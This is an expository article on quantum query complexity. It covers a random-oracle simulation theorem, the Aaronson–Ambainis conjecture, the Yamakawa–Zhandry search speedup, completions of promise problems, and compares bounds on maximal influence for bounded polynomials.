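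The assumption PromiseBPP = PromiseBQP lets a classical computer answer only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a block of positions has a total weight clearly above some threshold η. The simulation therefore can't note which positions come up most often, as a quantum computer could. Instead, it starts with all positions, repeatedly splits the blocks in half and discards the light halves. For an algorithm with T queries, the weights add up to at most T, so at most T/η blocks survive each round. With T = 10, η = 0.01 and 2¹⁰⁰ positions, this is at most 1,000 blocks in each of 100 rounds, so about 200,000 estimates are enough. Under the assumption, a classical computer can make all of them efficiently.

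It was already known that if PromiseBPP and PromiseBQP differ without an oracle, they also differ relative to a random oracle. This is not quite the converse of the new theorem, which is about algorithms that may fail on a few inputs.

For the same reason, Fortnow and Rogers's question is still open, since it requires an algorithm to be right on every input. There are 2ⁿ inputs of length n, so the simulation can be allowed to fail on only about one oracle string in 2ⁿ for each input. Turturean's bound on the number of queries grows as δ⁻⁸, where δ is the failure rate, and for n = 100 this factor alone is 2⁸⁰⁰. If the bound depended on log(1/δ) instead, that number would be about 69, and even a fixed power of it would be manageable.

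Such a logarithmic bound would imply that PromiseBPP equals PromiseBQP relative to a random oracle if and only if they are equal without one. *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* proves such a bound for algorithms with few rounds of queries. The equivalence therefore holds unconditionally for quantum circuits whose depth is at most a power of log n, if the classical algorithms may take quasipolynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial.

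A sharper bound on influence could not extend this to all quantum algorithms. When one of the answers is rare, every bit has a small influence, even if an algorithm gives some bit a large query weight. For example, the AND of 20 bits is 1 on about one input in a million. Flipping a bit changes the value only if the other 19 bits are all 1, so each influence is only about two in a million. Yet an algorithm that reads the bits in order gives the first one a query weight of 1.

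### Speedups that the theorem does not limit

Soon after PSI's announcement, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Quantum supremacy means that a quantum computer performs some task that no classical computer can perform in a reasonable time. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of supremacy, for yes-or-no problems relative to random oracles, and that he and Ambainis had already conjectured that this kind does not exist.

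Shor's factoring algorithm is unaffected because its central step works on a periodic list, which is far from random. Of the 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, fewer than 2^1,001 repeat with a period of at most 1,000. A classical simulation could be right on all but one in 2^100 strings and still fail on every one of these periodic strings. Guaranteeing success on them would require a δ so small that the bound on queries would far exceed the length of the string.

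Simulations of quantum physics and chemistry generally do not use an oracle. A computer that calculates the energy of a molecule, for instance, starts with a short description of the molecule. The calculation is the hard part, and the query model does not measure its difficulty.

Polynomial speedups also remain possible, even on random inputs. One example is the tribes function with 2²⁰ tribes of 20 bits each, which is 1 if some tribe consists entirely of 1s. On a random input, a classical algorithm can read each tribe until it finds a 0, which takes about two queries per tribe, or roughly two million queries. It cannot do much better, because any tribe it skips might be the one that consists of 1s. A quantum computer can search the tribes with Grover's algorithm in about 800 steps of 40 queries each, or around 30,000 queries. The classical number of queries is roughly proportional to the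 number of tribes and the quantum number to its square root, so the speedup is about quadratic.

### An exponential speedup for a search problem

In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found an exponential quantum speedup relative to a random oracle. Their problem is a search problem, which asks for a solution instead of a yes-or-no answer. It uses an error-correcting code, a collection of strings called codewords. The codewords are written in a large alphabet, and any two of them differ in many positions. The oracle assigns a random bit to each pair of a position and a symbol, and the task is to find a codeword whose symbols, in their positions, are all assigned the bit 1.

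If the codewords have 100 symbols, each is a solution with probability only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but there are so many codewords that many are solutions. A classical algorithm can easily find suitable symbols for each position separately, but a string of such symbols is almost never a codeword. Yamakawa and Zhandry proved that every classical algorithm needs exponentially many queries, while their quantum algorithm needs only polynomially many. The quantum algorithm prepares a superposition of strings whose symbols all have the bit 1, and uses a Fourier transform and a decoding procedure to single out the codewords. A classical computer can then check the solution with 100 queries.

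This does not contradict the simulation conjecture, which is about the probability of a single yes-or-no outcome. We can turn the search into a yes-or-no question by asking whether the quantum algorithm's output passes the check. On nearly every oracle, it passes with probability close to 1, so a classical algorithm can answer "yes" without making any queries, but that answer does not help it find a solution.

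We could also try to build a solution bit by bit, using a classical algorithm to estimate how likely the quantum algorithm's output is to continue with a 0 or a 1, given the bits chosen so far. But the quantum algorithm may produce any of a huge number of solutions. The probability that its output starts with a particular k bits is typically around 2⁻ᵏ, so the estimates must be more accurate than that. Turturean's bound grows as ε⁻¹⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so by the hundredth bit it includes a factor of 2¹⁴⁰⁰.

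The number of rounds does not explain the difference either. Yamakawa and Zhandry's algorithm makes all its queries in a single round, and one-round quantum algorithms for yes-or-no problems were already known to have an efficient classical simulation before Turturean's proof.

### Completing a promise problem

According to the theorem, a superpolynomial quantum speedup on most of a yes-or-no problem's allowed inputs is possible only if few strings satisfy the problem's promise. But many such promises still do not allow that speedup. For example, only about one in five million 100-bit strings has exactly 25 ones. In *A Framework for Ruling Out Quantum Speedups*, Huffstutler, Kapshikar and colleagues (2026) proved that if a quantum algorithm can answer a yes-or-no question about strings with a fixed number of ones using Q queries, a deterministic classical algorithm can answer it using O(Q¹⁰)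 queries. The previous best exponent was 18.

Their framework is based on completions. A completion of a promise problem is a yes-or-no function on all strings that gives the correct answer wherever the promise holds. It may give any answer on the other strings, and the aim is to choose those answers so that the whole function is easy to compute.

Huffstutler and colleagues showed that quantum algorithms have at most a polynomial advantage over deterministic ones exactly when some completion is at most polynomially harder for a quantum computer than the original problem. The proof is short:

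- If an efficient decision tree solves the problem, we can run it on every string, including those that violate the promise. Its outputs define a completion that is just as easy to compute.
- If a completion is easy for a quantum computer, it is also easy for a classical one, because for functions without a promise the two kinds of query complexity are polynomially related. The classical algorithm for the completion also solves the original problem.

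For example, telling constant strings from strings that are half 1s takes one quantum query but many deterministic ones. Every completion of this problem is therefore hard, however we choose the answers for the other strings.

The simplest completion answers "no" whenever a string violates the promise. It works if an algorithm can check the promise with few queries. Another completion takes a polynomial that approximates the answers and rounds its value on every string. This works if the polynomial never comes too close to the midpoint between the two answers, but a bounded polynomial may come too close on strings outside the promise. One could try to push it away from the midpoint by adding small multiples of other polynomials. Huffstutler and colleagues proved that deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete, even given a full table of the polynomials' values.

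The short proof of 10 November 2026, by Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, applies this approach to most inputs instead of all. Let δ now be the fraction of all strings that satisfy the promise, and suppose a quantum algorithm solves the problem with Q queries. Huffstutler and colleagues allow the completion to be wrong on a fraction ε of the allowed strings, and obtain a deterministic algorithm that uses

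O(Q⁶/(εδ)²)

queries and is right on all the others.

To see where the exponents come from, let C = O(Q²) bound both the total influence of a suitable completion and the cost of its fractional certificates at the allowed inputs. The algorithm repeatedly queries an influential variable of the completion. As long as it would still be wrong on a fraction e of all strings, the next variable has an average influence of at least the order of e²/C², by the certificate-influence inequality. Each query lowers the total influence on average by the influence of the variable it reads. The total starts at O(C), so O(C³/e²) queries are enough. Substituting εδ for e and O(Q²) for C gives the bound.

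Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder took only the certificate-influence inequality from Turturean. They had already arrived at ideas similar to the rest of the argument. At first their result covered only promise problems. Ashley Montanaro, who had proved one of the first special cases of the conjecture in 2012, asked whether the argument also worked for bounded polynomials, and they added an appendix showing that it does.

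For promise problems, the short proof gives a better bound than the greedy simulation based on Turturean's theorem. Even with the sharpest form of that theorem, the greedy simulation needs on the order of Q⁷/(εδ)^3.5 queries. Reducing the permitted failure rate ε tenfold multiplies this bound by about 3,200 and the short proof's bound by 100.

### How good are the bounds on influence?

The order is reversed for the influence itself, where Turturean's bound is the strongest of the three from 2026. The table omits constant factors and compares these three bounds with the exponential bound of Defant and colleagues and with a stronger bound that nobody has proved.

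| Source | Largest influence is at least of order | Factor lost from degree 10 to 20 | Factor lost when the variance halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turturean | Var^(5/2)/d⁶ | 64 | 5.7 |
| Blanc and colleagues | Var⁸/d¹² | 4,096 | 256 |
| Huffstutler and colleagues | Var¹²/d¹² | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Defant and colleagues | Var²/(d⁴e^(4d)) | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4 |
| Open question | Var²/d⁴ | 16 | 4 |

The last step of the short proof weakens the bound most. It gives an influence of order Var² divided by the square of the decision tree's depth, which is O(d⁶/Var⁵).

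At low degrees, the constants affect which bound is larger. For polynomials with values from −1 to 1 and variance 1 (the maximum), the bound of Defant and colleagues is 0.018 at degree 1, compared with Turturean's 0.00008. The bound of Defant and colleagues is also larger at degree 2, but Turturean's is larger from degree 3 onwards, and at degree 10 it is more than a hundred billion times as large.

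Turturean leaves open what the best exponents are. The average of n bits shows that the exponent of the variance must be at least 2. For this average, Turturean's method guarantees only an influence of order 1/n^(5/2), while the true influence is of order 1/n². For n = 10,000, the guarantee is too small by a factor of at least 100. The loss must occur in the step from certificates to influences, because the average has fractional certificates of total weight 1, the smallest possible.

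Turturean asks whether every function with fractional certificates of cost at most K has a variable of influence at least a constant times Var²/K². A positive answer would give a bound of order Var²/d⁴ for bounded polynomials of degree d, since K is O(d²) for them. The answer is yes for Boolean-valued functions, because the certificate-influence inequality gives a lower bound of 4·Var/K², which is stronger since the variance is at most 1/4.

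The tribes function shows that the exponent of the degree cannot be lower than 2. Grover's search over 2^w tribes of w bits, repeated enough to make errors very rare, accepts every input with probability close to the tribes function's value. This probability is a bounded polynomial of degree d, where d is about 2^(w/2), up to a power of w. Its variance stays above a fixed constant, but no variable has influence much above 2^(−w), which is about 1/d². The best exponent of the degree is therefore between 2 and Turturean's 6.

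The proof needs a permutation of the 1-inputs, but the determinant argument does not construct it. Turturean asks for a direct combinatorial construction, which is also still open. Blanc and colleagues have a swapping argument that works when all faces are empty, but they know of no way to extend it to the general case.
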